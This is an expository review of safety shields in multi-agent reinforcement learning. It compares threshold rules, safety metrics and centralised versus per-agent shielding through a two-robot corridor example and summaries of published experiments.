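# Safety thresholds and action shielding in multi-agent reinforcement learning

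## Shields, safety metrics and thresholds in a team of learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Each trial, called an episode, begins in some starting state and ends at a goal, a failure or a time limit. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or drones, act in one environment at the same time. These agents learn partly from their mistakes, and some mistakes break machines or injure people. A shield is a component between the agents and the environment that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. It does this by computing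 a number for an action, the safety metric, and comparing it with a set value, the threshold.

An example with two robots in a corridor shows most of the difficulties. Robots A and B face each other from opposite ends of a narrow stretch that is only wide enough for one robot, and each can advance or wait. The floor is wet, so a robot ordered to advance stays where it is one time in five. An order to wait always works. If both robots enter the narrow stretch, they collide. This collision is the violation, meaning the event that the safety specification forbids. When both robots receive the order to advance, the chance of a collision is therefore 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

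### From one learner to a team

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the usual formal description of a cooperative team, with a set of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. The joint action combines the actions all agents take at one time step; in the corridor there are four. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that joint action a moves the environment from state s to state s′, and the whole team receives one reward R(s, a). Each agent sees only its own observation, such as a camera image, and its local policy maps the history of those observations to an action. The local policies together form the joint policy. Since each agent draws its action separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

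Both T and R take the joint action as input, so the risk of one agent's action depends on what the other agents do. When A advances, the risk is zero if B waits and 64% if B advances. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that the other agents' policies keep changing while they learn, so an action that was acceptable earlier may no longer be, even though the corridor is unchanged.

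If the whole team is treated as a single agent that picks joint actions, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million. According to Amato, the most common arrangement is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information available, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. A shield that checks joint actions is therefore easy to use during training, but it may lack the information it needs during execution.

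### Why penalties do not make exploration safe

An agent that always took the best action it knew would never discover a better one, so training includes exploration. A common exploration rule is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows what it has learned so far. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use this rule in their experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

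Subtracting reward for each collision discourages collisions, but an agent has to collide before it receives the penalty, and it may have to collide many times before it learns to avoid them. Exploration can also cause collisions after the agents have learned. Suppose the robots have learned a perfect arrangement in which A goes first and B waits, but both still explore with ε = 0.1, choosing between the two actions with equal probability when they explore. B then advances on 5% of steps, so each time A advances it runs a 3.2% risk of a collision (0.05 × 0.64). No penalty lowers this figure, because B's exploratory choices ignore what it has learned. Under exploration rules that favour actions with a high learned value, a heavy penalty makes the bad action rarer but does not rule it out.

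The designer must also decide how large the penalty should be. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that a weighted sum of reward and penalty needs tuning and guarantees nothing about violations. Lagrangian methods tune the penalty's weight automatically, raising it while violations exceed a limit and lowering it when they fall below. The agent may still commit violations while the weight is too small, and it learns slowly if the weight starts too large.

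Experiments with one learning agent mostly bear this out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. The car's reward rose over time, but it was still crashing when training ended. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster. In a grid world, they also tried a large penalty for unsafe actions. The agent given this penalty never reached the maximum reward, although an unshielded agent without it did. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) gave an agent one point for reaching a goal and took one away for slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent settled on a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training. However, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and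 colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the method's originators, includes a demonstration in which an unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid a second drone and earned about as much as the shielded one. Penalties can thus produce a careful policy eventually, but they do not prevent unsafe actions while the agent is still learning. This period is likely to be worse in a team, since every agent's exploration adds to the risk the others face.

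### Before the choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in the form that most later work builds on. Their shield needs a safety specification written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows") and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm uses these to set up a game in which the environment plays against the agent, and computes the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then allows exactly those actions that keep the agent within this set, which requires looking ahead. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, and its valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds while up to two litres a second flow in. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The researchers also proved that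 the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a later violation under the model.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In *preemptive* shielding, or pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In *post-posed* shielding, or post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a fallback action, such as braking or staying still. Some systems end the episode instead. An intervention is any instance in which a shield blocks or replaces an action.

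Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the learner, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, even around a policy that has finished training, but it can be unclear which action should receive the reward. Suppose both robots propose to advance, and the shield lets A go and makes B wait. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either punishing B's proposed action or crediting it with the reward that followed from waiting. In the second case, B may well learn that proposing to advance brings reward, and it will keep proposing it as long as a shield is there to stop it. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training because the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield actually executed.

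A less intrusive variant lets the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. When Alshiekh and colleagues tested agents in a 15 by 9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route.

### The set of allowed actions

Mathematically, a shield is a function that assigns to each state s a set of allowed actions. Pranger and Könighofer write the threshold test into the definition:

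σ(s) = { a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ }

Here risk(s, a) is the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and behaves as safely as possible from then on, and δ is the threshold. The original 2017 shield did not use probabilities. It blocked any action that could lead to a violation according to its model, which amounts to δ = 0. Könighofer and colleagues observe that this can be too strict to be useful when some small risk is unavoidable. Other researchers set the threshold on the probability of staying safe instead. Brorholt and colleagues, for example, require that probability to be at least 1 − θ. A "high" threshold is strict in one convention and lax in the other, so it is clearer to call a threshold conservative if it blocks more actions and permissive if it blocks fewer.

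If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the shield sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give the formula

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z

in which S(s, a) is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the total probability that the original policy π gave to allowed actions. If the shield allows nothing in some state, a default policy takes over. Pranger and Könighofer fall back in that case on the least risky actions available.

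To apply the formula to a team, suppose that in the corridor A advances with probability 0.7 and B, independently, with probability 0.6. The table gives the probabilities of the four joint actions before and after a shield removes the dangerous one, in which both agents advance. Z, the total probability of the other three before shielding, is 0.58.

| Joint action | Before the shield | After the shield |
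|---|---|---|
| Both advance | 0.42 | 0 |
| A advances, B waits | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| A waits, B advances | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Both wait | 0.12 | 0.21 |

In the last column A still advances 48% of the time and B 31% of the time, but never together. Two robots that sample their actions independently cannot produce this pattern, because they would advance together on about 15% of steps. The masked joint policy is therefore no longer a product of local policies, which is the underlying problem with giving each agent its own shield.

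### Four outcomes of a threshold test

Each time a shield compares a metric with a threshold, it makes a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty, as a medical test does. Either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | True risk acceptable | True risk unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Shield allows the action | Correct pass | Missed danger |
| Shield blocks the action | False block | Correct block |

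A shield would avoid both errors if its metric equalled the true risk and its threshold equalled the highest acceptable risk, but in practice it works from an estimate. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action with an estimated 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state, in an application that tolerates 20%. A shield that assumes the worst blocks the action, which is a false block if the true chance is 15%. A shield that assumes the best allows it, which lets a danger through if the true chance is 25%.

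False blocks are harder to notice than missed dangers, which eventually show up as violations. They reduce reward, since an erroneous shield may discard the best safe action, and they limit the agents' experience. Brorholt and colleagues warn that an overly conservative shield can stop exploration altogether, cutting off the data that would have corrected the shield.

A false block should be defined as an intervention against an action whose true risk was acceptable. In a random environment, the outcome of an action does not show whether its risk was acceptable. When both robots receive the order to advance, nobody gets hurt 36% of the time, because at least one robot fails to move, but the order is still reckless. Shperberg and colleagues note the same difficulty for shields that learn from accidents, since a catastrophic action may do harm only sporadically. Equally, a collision after an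 action with a risk of one in a thousand does not show that the shield should have blocked it. A blocked action also has no outcome to judge, because the environment never carried it out. Estimating the true risk takes many trials, usually in a simulator. For example, it takes 59 accident-free repetitions to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 5%.

With several agents, even the true risk of an action depends on what we assume the others will do. The risk of A's advance is zero if B is sure to wait, 3.2% if B follows its learned policy with the exploration described above, and 64% if B advances. With a tolerance of 5%, blocking A's advance is a false block under the first two assumptions and correct under the third. A report of false blocks in a team is hard to interpret unless it includes the assumption about teammates.

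### A threshold on each action and a budget for the episode

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning limits something else. In a constrained Markov decision process, the framework that Kushwaha and colleagues survey, each step carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent seeks the highest reward among policies that satisfy

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The left-hand side is the average total cost of an episode, with a discount factor γ that can give later costs less weight, and d is the cost budget. In the multi-agent version, costs depend on the joint action, so a team can share one budget for collisions. Papers often call d a threshold too, but unlike a threshold on each action, it limits the policy's average cost rather than the risk of a single step.

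Meeting a limit on the risk of each step does not guarantee meeting a limit on the risk of the whole episode, or the reverse. If A advances on ten steps of an episode at a collision risk of 3.2% each time, every step passes a threshold of 5%, yet the chance of at least one collision is about 28%. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same effect in a small example with a single agent. Their specification limits the risk to 0.1 over four steps, which permits one use of a risky action. A shield that checks only whether the limit is still attainable from the present state will allow that action at every step, because it keeps no record of the risk already taken. Brorholt and colleagues accept this flaw in their own shield for computational reasons.

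A team can also stay within its budget while taking steps that a threshold would block. Suppose that both robots receive the order to advance once in every tenth episode and otherwise behave perfectly. They average 0.064 collisions per episode, which is within a budget of 0.1, but any threshold below 64% would have blocked each of those steps. This is why *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, concludes that limits on expected cost cannot certify individual actions. The survey adds that a shield's guarantee depends on a valid model and continuous enforcement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) similarly objects that many budget methods meet their limit only on average or in the long run, and that dangerous violations may still occur during training.

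A budget permits useful behaviour that a strict shield forbids. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) construct a one-agent problem with a budget of 0.5 in which the best policy chooses between a risky action and a safe one with equal probability. A classic shield always blocks the risky action, so the agent loses the reward. Their method includes the remaining budget in the state and mixes in the safest known action just often enough to stay within that budget. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its safety critic, the learned function that estimates future cost.

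A threshold can enforce a budget, though crudely. If an episode contains at most ten risky steps and the chance of a collision must stay below 10%, a threshold of 1% per step is enough, provided that some action always passes. In the corridor, the 3.2% risk of advancing exceeds this threshold, so A could not advance until B explores less.

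## Choosing the safety metric and how to compare it with a threshold

The 3.2% collision risk in the corridor was easy to calculate because we know how often a robot slips and how often B explores. Designers of real systems rarely have both figures. If they have a good model of the environment, a program can compute the probability of a violation; otherwise, a neural network can learn to estimate the risk from experience. For moving vehicles, a formula can also convert distances and speeds into a safety margin. These metrics need different information and fail in different ways, so a threshold that suits one may be useless for another.

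### Violation probability from model checking

Model checking is a group of algorithms that calculate whether a model satisfies a specification or, if the model includes chance, how probably it does so. The model is usually a Markov decision process, which lists states, actions and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) for a single decision-maker. The calculation runs backwards from the violations. Let p₀(s) be 1 if s is a violation state and 0 otherwise. Violation states keep the value 1. For every other state, the lowest achievable probability of a violation within k steps is

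pₖ(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of one action, val(a), is this sum for that action alone. Suppose that an action takes a robot onto an icy patch one time in ten, and that even the most careful driving on the patch ends in a crash one time in five. The value of the action is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Like the risk in Pranger and Könighofer's rule, this value assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards, but a learning agent often behaves less safely. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* that a series of bad choices can still cause a violation with high probability. They mention a more cautious metric that assumes the worst later choices. A limit on that metric holds whatever the agent does afterwards, but it may rule out every action. Other shields calculate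 what the risk would be if a fixed backup policy took over.

The designer must also choose the number of steps k, known as the horizon, because a threshold of 5% has no clear meaning without it. A risk of 0.1% per step adds up to about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand, and it approaches certainty in a system that never stops. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a probabilistic shield with an endless horizon would therefore be almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk. The review suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

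The model must also include the other agents. Jansen and colleagues built theirs for one learning agent among several moving ones. They watched the other agents in small environments, counted how often each took a given turn when the learner was in a given direction, and converted the counts into probabilities. They left out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which items the learner had already collected, which reduced one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They also calculated the risk of a crash with each agent separately, then combined these risks as if the crashes were independent. Under that assumption, risks of 0.02 and 0.05 combine to 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069.

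Both simplifications suit agents with fixed behavior. In a team of learners, the counts go out of date as policies change, and crashes are not independent because the agents react to one another. The calculated risk is then wrong for the team, even though it is exact for the model.

### A safety critic's estimate

A safety critic needs no such model. It is usually a neural network that takes a state and a proposed action and outputs an estimate Q(s, a) of the future risk. In a common form of training, each step the agent takes provides a target for this estimate:

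target = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if the step caused a violation and 0 otherwise, a′ is the agent's next action, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Repeated updates propagate the estimated risk from violations back to the actions that led to them. The critic can learn without specified transition probabilities, but it needs examples of violations. It therefore tends to be least reliable early in training, when exploration is most dangerous, and in states that the agents have rarely visited.

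Even a well-trained critic's output differs from a model checker's. The critic's estimate normally describes the policy that chose a′, so an action gets a higher risk estimate under a careless policy than under a careful one. Discounting lowers the estimate. With γ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen ten steps from now contributes only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so a threshold of 0.4 would allow the action that leads to it. It is therefore hard to derive a critic's threshold from an acceptable accident rate, and designers usually have to find it by experiment.

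In a team, the critic's inputs matter as much as its training. Suppose a critic for robot A takes only A's action as input, and B has waited on 95% of steps so far. The critic learns a 3.2% collision risk for advancing. If B's policy changes so that it advances half the time, the true risk rises to 32%, but the estimate stays near 3.2% until the critic trains on new collisions. A critic that takes the joint action as input can estimate a separate risk for each of B's two actions, but the shield then needs B's action as input before A moves.

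### A barrier function of distance and speed

Control engineers often measure safety in metres instead of probabilities. A barrier function h is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For two robots driving towards each other, a simple version is

h = d − d_min − (v_A² + v_B²) / 2b

where d is the distance between them, d_min is the smallest permitted distance, v_A and v_B are their speeds, and b is the rate at which each can brake. The last term is their combined stopping distance. If h is positive, the robots can still stop in time.

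A shield that intervened only when h reached zero would have to brake hard at the last moment. Barrier methods therefore also limit how fast the margin may shrink:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the robots are 5 metres apart, both drive at 1 metre per second, both can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, and they must stay half a metre apart. Each needs 1 metre to stop, so h is 2.5 metres. After another half-second at the same speed, they are 4 metres apart and h is 1.5. With α = 0.2 the margin may fall only to 2.0, and the shield blocks the action. With α = 0.5 it may fall to 1.25, and the shield allows it.

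The calculation needs positions, speeds and braking power, but no probabilities or examples of crashes. Its errors come from errors in those physical quantities. If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as strong as assumed, each robot needs 2 metres to stop. The true margin is then 0.5 metres at the start and −0.5 metres after the half-second that the shield allowed. A designer can make the shield more conservative by lowering α, assuming weaker brakes or raising d_min.

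Writing a barrier by hand becomes difficult when many agents interact. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, train a neural network to represent it. Their network treats agents as points in a graph, which allows the number of neighbours to vary. Training has two stages. A team first learns its task without explicit safety constraints, and the researchers then freeze its policy. Next, a second network learns to output a barrier value and a correction, which the system adds to the original action:

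final action = original action + λ · correction

For each training state, an optimisation program calculates a safe action, and the network learns to imitate it. Training also adds penalties when h has the wrong sign or shrinks too quickly.

Deng and colleagues tested the method in a simulation in which agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding or leaving the area. The violation rate fell from 31.2% for the original policy to 3.3%, while the share of landmarks covered fell from 84.8% to 82.9%. A Lagrangian method had a violation rate of 8.4% and covered 80.9% of the landmarks. A multi-agent form of constrained policy optimisation had the lowest violation rate, 2.3%, but covered only 72.7% of the landmarks.

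The barrier method gave a good compromise, but not the "zero-violation" safety promised in the abstract. The network only approximates the safe actions from the optimisation program, and nothing checks the corrected action before the agent carries it out. The violation figures also need caution, because the paper defines the violation rate as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which would be 15.2% for the original policy, not the reported 31.2%. The first training stage has no barrier, so it should take place in a simulator. Deng and colleagues add that a poor original policy may cause constant corrections or leave agents blocking one another in narrow passages.

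### Absolute and relative limits

Pranger and Könighofer's threshold test is an absolute rule, since it compares the risk with a fixed number. With val(a) as the metric and λ as the limit, it allows an action if val(a) ≤ λ. Such a rule may block every action in a state where some risk is unavoidable, so it needs a fallback. Jansen and colleagues proposed comparing each action with the safest one available instead. Their δ-shield allows action a if

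δ · val(a) ≤ optval

where optval is the value of the safest action and δ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by δ makes the rule easier to read, because the risk may be at most 1/δ times the lowest achievable risk. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

Suppose that an agent can choose between three actions with violation probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40.

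| Rule | Highest risk allowed | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, λ = 0.01 | 0.01 | none |
| Relative, δ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Relative, δ = 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Relative, δ = 0.05 | 0.40 | all three |

The relative rule always leaves at least one action, since the safest action always satisfies it. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule for this reason. However, a relative rule can also allow actions that are too risky. If the three risks were 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, a δ of 0.5 would allow all of them. An absolute rule with a threshold below 0.30 would reject all three. If it then fell back on the least risky action, it would carry out the first, and the lack of an acceptable action could serve as a warning that the team is already in danger.

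A relative rule can also use the probability of staying safe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which the safest action has a 75% chance of avoiding a violation and λ is 0.6. The absolute rule requires every action to have at least a 60% chance, while the relative rule requires only 60% of the best chance, or 45%. This rule differs considerably from the δ-shield, which compares risks. In the three-action example, the chances of staying safe are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60, so setting λ = 0.6 lowers the requirement to 0.588 and allows even the action that fails 40% of the time. When risks are small, the chances of staying safe are all close to 1 and so are their ratios, even if one risk is many times another.

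### What the δ-shield achieved

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man. The learning agent collected dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts that moved according to fixed probabilities. It gained 10 points per dot, lost one point per step, and gained or lost 500 at the end of a game. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The results are averaged over a training phase of 300 games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
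|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but the agent almost never won against three or more ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that several ghosts can surround the agent, and that a ten-step horizon is too short to prevent this. An action can therefore look safe within the horizon and still lead into a trap. A longer horizon would help, but the calculations for the largest maze already took about six hours on a single processor core.

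In a second experiment, a forklift learned to collect packages in a warehouse with other forklifts, and the researchers varied how many crossings near the exit the shield covered. With none covered, the forklift scored −186 and completed 16% of its runs. Covering two, four and eight crossings raised the score to −27.6, 303 and 420, and the completion rate to 31%, 59% and 71%. Covering more than eight made little difference, presumably because most of the danger was near the crowded exit.

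Both experiments had only one learning agent, since the ghosts and the other forklifts did not learn. They also compared performance with and without a shield, but did not compare different thresholds. Jansen and colleagues do not report the values of δ, and their shield relaxed δ when the agent stopped making progress. The results support shielding in general but do not show which δ to choose.

### When the safest action has no risk

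The δ-shield has a weakness that does not appear in the three-action example. If the safest action carries no risk, then optval = 0 and the rule becomes δ · val(a) ≤ 0. For any positive δ, this holds only if val(a) is also zero. The shield then blocks an action with a one-in-a-million risk as well as one with a 40% risk, and changing δ from 0.9 to 0.001 makes no difference. Only δ = 0 allows the slightly risky action, but it also allows every other action.

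This situation is common because many systems can avoid all risk by doing nothing. In the corridor, waiting is safe for A, so a δ-shield on A's own actions would never let it advance while B might still explore. If B had the same kind of shield, both robots would wait forever. The relative rule based on the probability of staying safe avoids this problem because, when the safest action is certain to be safe, it allows any action whose probability of staying safe is at least λ. With λ = 0.95, A could advance at a risk of 3.2%.

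*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed the weakness in experiments. It compared shields for a single agent in four simulated environments, including two drone deliveries and a power-management problem. Every environment had at least one policy that avoided violations completely, so the δ-shield behaved exactly like a shield with no tolerance for risk, whatever the value of δ. In a small grid with slippery cells, the δ-shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent trained purely for reward.

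Heck and colleagues also tried an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest achievable risk. This avoids the problem with zero, but small differences can accumulate over many steps. In the power-management problem, the reward-seeking agent had a 47.9% chance of a violation without a shield. The additive shield, with an overall limit of 1%, allowed every action, so the chance remained 47.9%. In several other cases, the additive shield permitted no risk.

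Heck and colleagues prove that, once a specification accepts some risk, no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two places, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the overall probability of a violation may not exceed 50%. If the two places are equally likely, a policy that picks the fatal action in only one of them meets the limit, but a policy that picks it in both always ends in a violation. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the first place, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing the fatal action in both places would exceed the limit.

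The shield designed by Heck and colleagues accepts some unnecessary interventions and uses the history of the episode. It starts by tolerating no risk. When the agent proposes a new choice, the shield blocks it and then, between episodes, calculates the worst risk that any policy could reach if the choice were allowed. If that risk is within the overall limit, the shield permits the choice in later episodes. In the power-management problem, this kept the risk at about 1% while allowing 79% of choices, compared with 77% for the zero-tolerance shield. For a reward-seeking drone with a limit of 20%, the risk was 16% and the shield allowed 54% of choices instead of 21%. These results show that a bound on the total risk can leave the agent considerable freedom, but the method requires a complete and correct model.

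### Making risky actions rarer instead of blocking them

A threshold treats two almost identical actions very differently if one falls just above it and the other just below. Probabilistic logic shields avoid this by making each action rarer in proportion to its risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduced them for a single agent. They need the probability P(safe | s, a) that an action is safe, but not a full model of the environment. The new policy is

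π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

where P_π(safe | s) is the average probability of safety under the original policy π. The formula has the same structure as the masking formula for an ordinary shield, with a probability in place of the 0 or 1.

Suppose an agent has three actions with risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40, and chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying each probability by that action's chance of staying safe gives 0.490, 0.285 and 0.120, which add up to 0.895. Dividing by this total gives a new policy of about (0.55, 0.32, 0.13), and the risk per choice falls from 10.5% to about 8.1%. A δ-shield with δ = 0.25 would instead remove the third action from the original policy, leaving (0.625, 0.375, 0) with a risk of 3.1%.

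Reweighting never increases the average risk. If p is an action's probability of being safe, the new average probability of safety is E[p²] / E[p], where E denotes the average under the original policy. This is at least E[p], because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. The improvement may be slight, however, and reweighting removes only actions that are certain to be unsafe.

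Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to teams by giving each agent its own shield. The agent's rules are written in ProbLog, a language for logical statements with probabilities. They prove that the shielded policies are at least as safe as the originals according to each agent's own shield. This guarantee holds on average, not at every step.

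Reweighting can leave much of the risk in place. In the corridor example, suppose again that A advances with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.6, and that each robot's shield uses the other's original policy to calculate the risk. Reweighting lowers these probabilities to 0.59 for A and 0.45 for B. The chance of a collision on that step falls from 26.9% to 17.1%, whereas a shield that blocked the dangerous joint action would reduce it to zero.

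The multi-agent experiments concern cooperation more than physical danger. In the game Stag Hunt, two players earn most by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone is penalized. Hunting a hare gives a small, certain reward. Unshielded agents almost always hunted hares and earned about 2 points per step. With a shield that ruled out hares, they always cooperated and earned 5, because hunting the stag was the only action left.

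A version on a grid is more informative because the agents also have to find the stag and each other. They can instead gather plants for a small reward. Chatterji and Acar compared a weak shield, which encouraged cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, with a strong one, which encouraged it everywhere. The table gives averages per episode late in training.

| Two agents on a grid | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
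|---|---|---|---|
| Stags caught together | 0.1 | 12.8 | 77.3 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| Plants gathered | 18.7 | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| Reward | 13.7 | 68.5 | 386.9 |

The shields greatly increased cooperation and reward, but they also at least doubled the number of penalties, the closest thing in this game to an accident. Average safety was still about 95% by the shields' own measure, because that measure defined "safe" as following the rules for cooperation. A high safety score is therefore little evidence that agents avoid harm unless the rules describe that harm.

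Shields also affected the behaviour of unshielded agents. In groups of five, cooperation rose with the number of shielded agents, and the effect was strongest when all agents shared one neural network. Chatterji and Acar attribute this to shielded agents' training updates, which change the network that unshielded agents also use. They did not compare reweighting with a hard cut-off, so their results do not show which works better in a team. The arithmetic supports a hard cut-off for collisions, while reweighting is better suited to norms that agents may sometimes break.

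### Which way each number works

The symbols δ and λ mean different things in different shields. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes one shield more permissive and another more conservative, and λ can be a limit on risk, a required probability of safety, or the strength of a correction. The table lists the rules discussed so far, where P_safe is the probability of staying safe.

| Method | Number | Rule | Does a higher number make the shield stricter? |
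|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | none | no possible violation under the model | not applicable |
| Pranger and Könighofer | δ | risk ≤ δ | no |
| Brorholt and colleagues | θ | P_safe ≥ 1 − θ | no |
| Absolute limit on risk | λ | val(a) ≤ λ | no |
| δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues | δ | δ · val(a) ≤ optval | yes |
| Additive version tested by Heck and colleagues | δ | val(a) − optval ≤ δ | no |
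| History-based shield of Heck and colleagues | ν | total violation probability ≤ ν | no |
| Absolute rule in *Towards Responsible AI* | λ | P_safe ≥ λ | yes |
| Relative rule in *Towards Responsible AI* | λ | P_safe ≥ λ × best available P_safe | yes |
| Safety critic with an upper limit | limit | estimated risk ≤ limit | no |
| Barrier condition | α | next h ≥ (1 − α) × current h | no |
| Correction by Deng and colleagues | λ | adds λ × correction, without a test | yes, the correction is stronger |
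| Reweighting by Chatterji and Acar | none | multiplies each action's probability by its P_safe | not applicable |
| Cost budget | d | average cost per episode ≤ d | no |

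## Checking joint actions with one shield or several

All the metrics described so far can score a joint action if the shield has access to it. In the corridor, where only one robot at a time can pass through the narrow stretch, every joint action is safe except the one in which both robots advance. A shield that receives both proposed actions before either robot moves can apply this rule exactly. Two shields that cannot exchange information have to give each robot its own list of allowed actions, and the robots could then take any combination of actions from the two lists.

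| Arrangement | A's allowed actions | B's allowed actions | Safe joint actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shield for both robots | advance or wait, depending on B | advance or wait, depending on A | 3 of 3 |
| Separate shields, A has right of way | advance or wait | wait | 2 of 3 |
| Separate shields, each prepared for anything the other robot may do | wait | wait | 1 of 3 |

Adalat and colleagues describe an abstract problem with the same structure, in which the team gets the highest reward when the first agent acts and the second holds back. The most cautious arrangement rules out this joint action even though it is safe. Larger teams lose more safe joint actions. If ten robots share one doorway, eleven joint actions are safe: ten in which a single robot goes and one in which nobody does. Giving one robot right of way allows two of these, and the most cautious arrangement allows only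 one.

If B proposes to advance while A waits, and B's own shield stops it, this is a false block, since the joint action carried no risk. It can happen even if the shield's model is flawless, because the shield has no information about A's choice. A more permissive threshold would not help. If A might advance, B's worst-case risk is 64%, so B can go only if the threshold is at least that high, and a threshold that high would also let both agents advance and risk a collision.

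Most of the shields in this section allow no risk under their model, which amounts to a threshold of zero. They differ mainly in the information they use.

### One shield for the whole team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended the temporal-logic shields of Alshiekh and colleagues to teams. One of its examples is a strip of six cells with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each agent can move left, move right or stay.

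The construction starts with a coarse model of the environment that includes only what matters for safety. For the strip, the model records the distance between the agents and how each joint action changes that distance. For a search-and-rescue team, the researchers suggest that low-resolution satellite images of the terrain might be enough. A program then translates the safety rule into an automaton, a machine that reads the sequence of distances and joint actions and enters a bad state as soon as the sequence breaks the rule.

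As in the single-agent version, the program combines the model and the rule into a game against the environment. Here the whole team counts as one player and chooses a joint action in each state. The solution is the winning region, the set of states from which the team can always stay safe. To find it, the solver usually starts with every state that does not break the rule, then removes those from which the environment can force the team out of the set, repeating this until there are no more states to remove.

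During training, the shield allows any joint action that keeps the game inside the winning region. It replaces any other joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. For example, if blue stays and orange proposes to move left into blue, the shield makes orange stay, and orange receives a small penalty.

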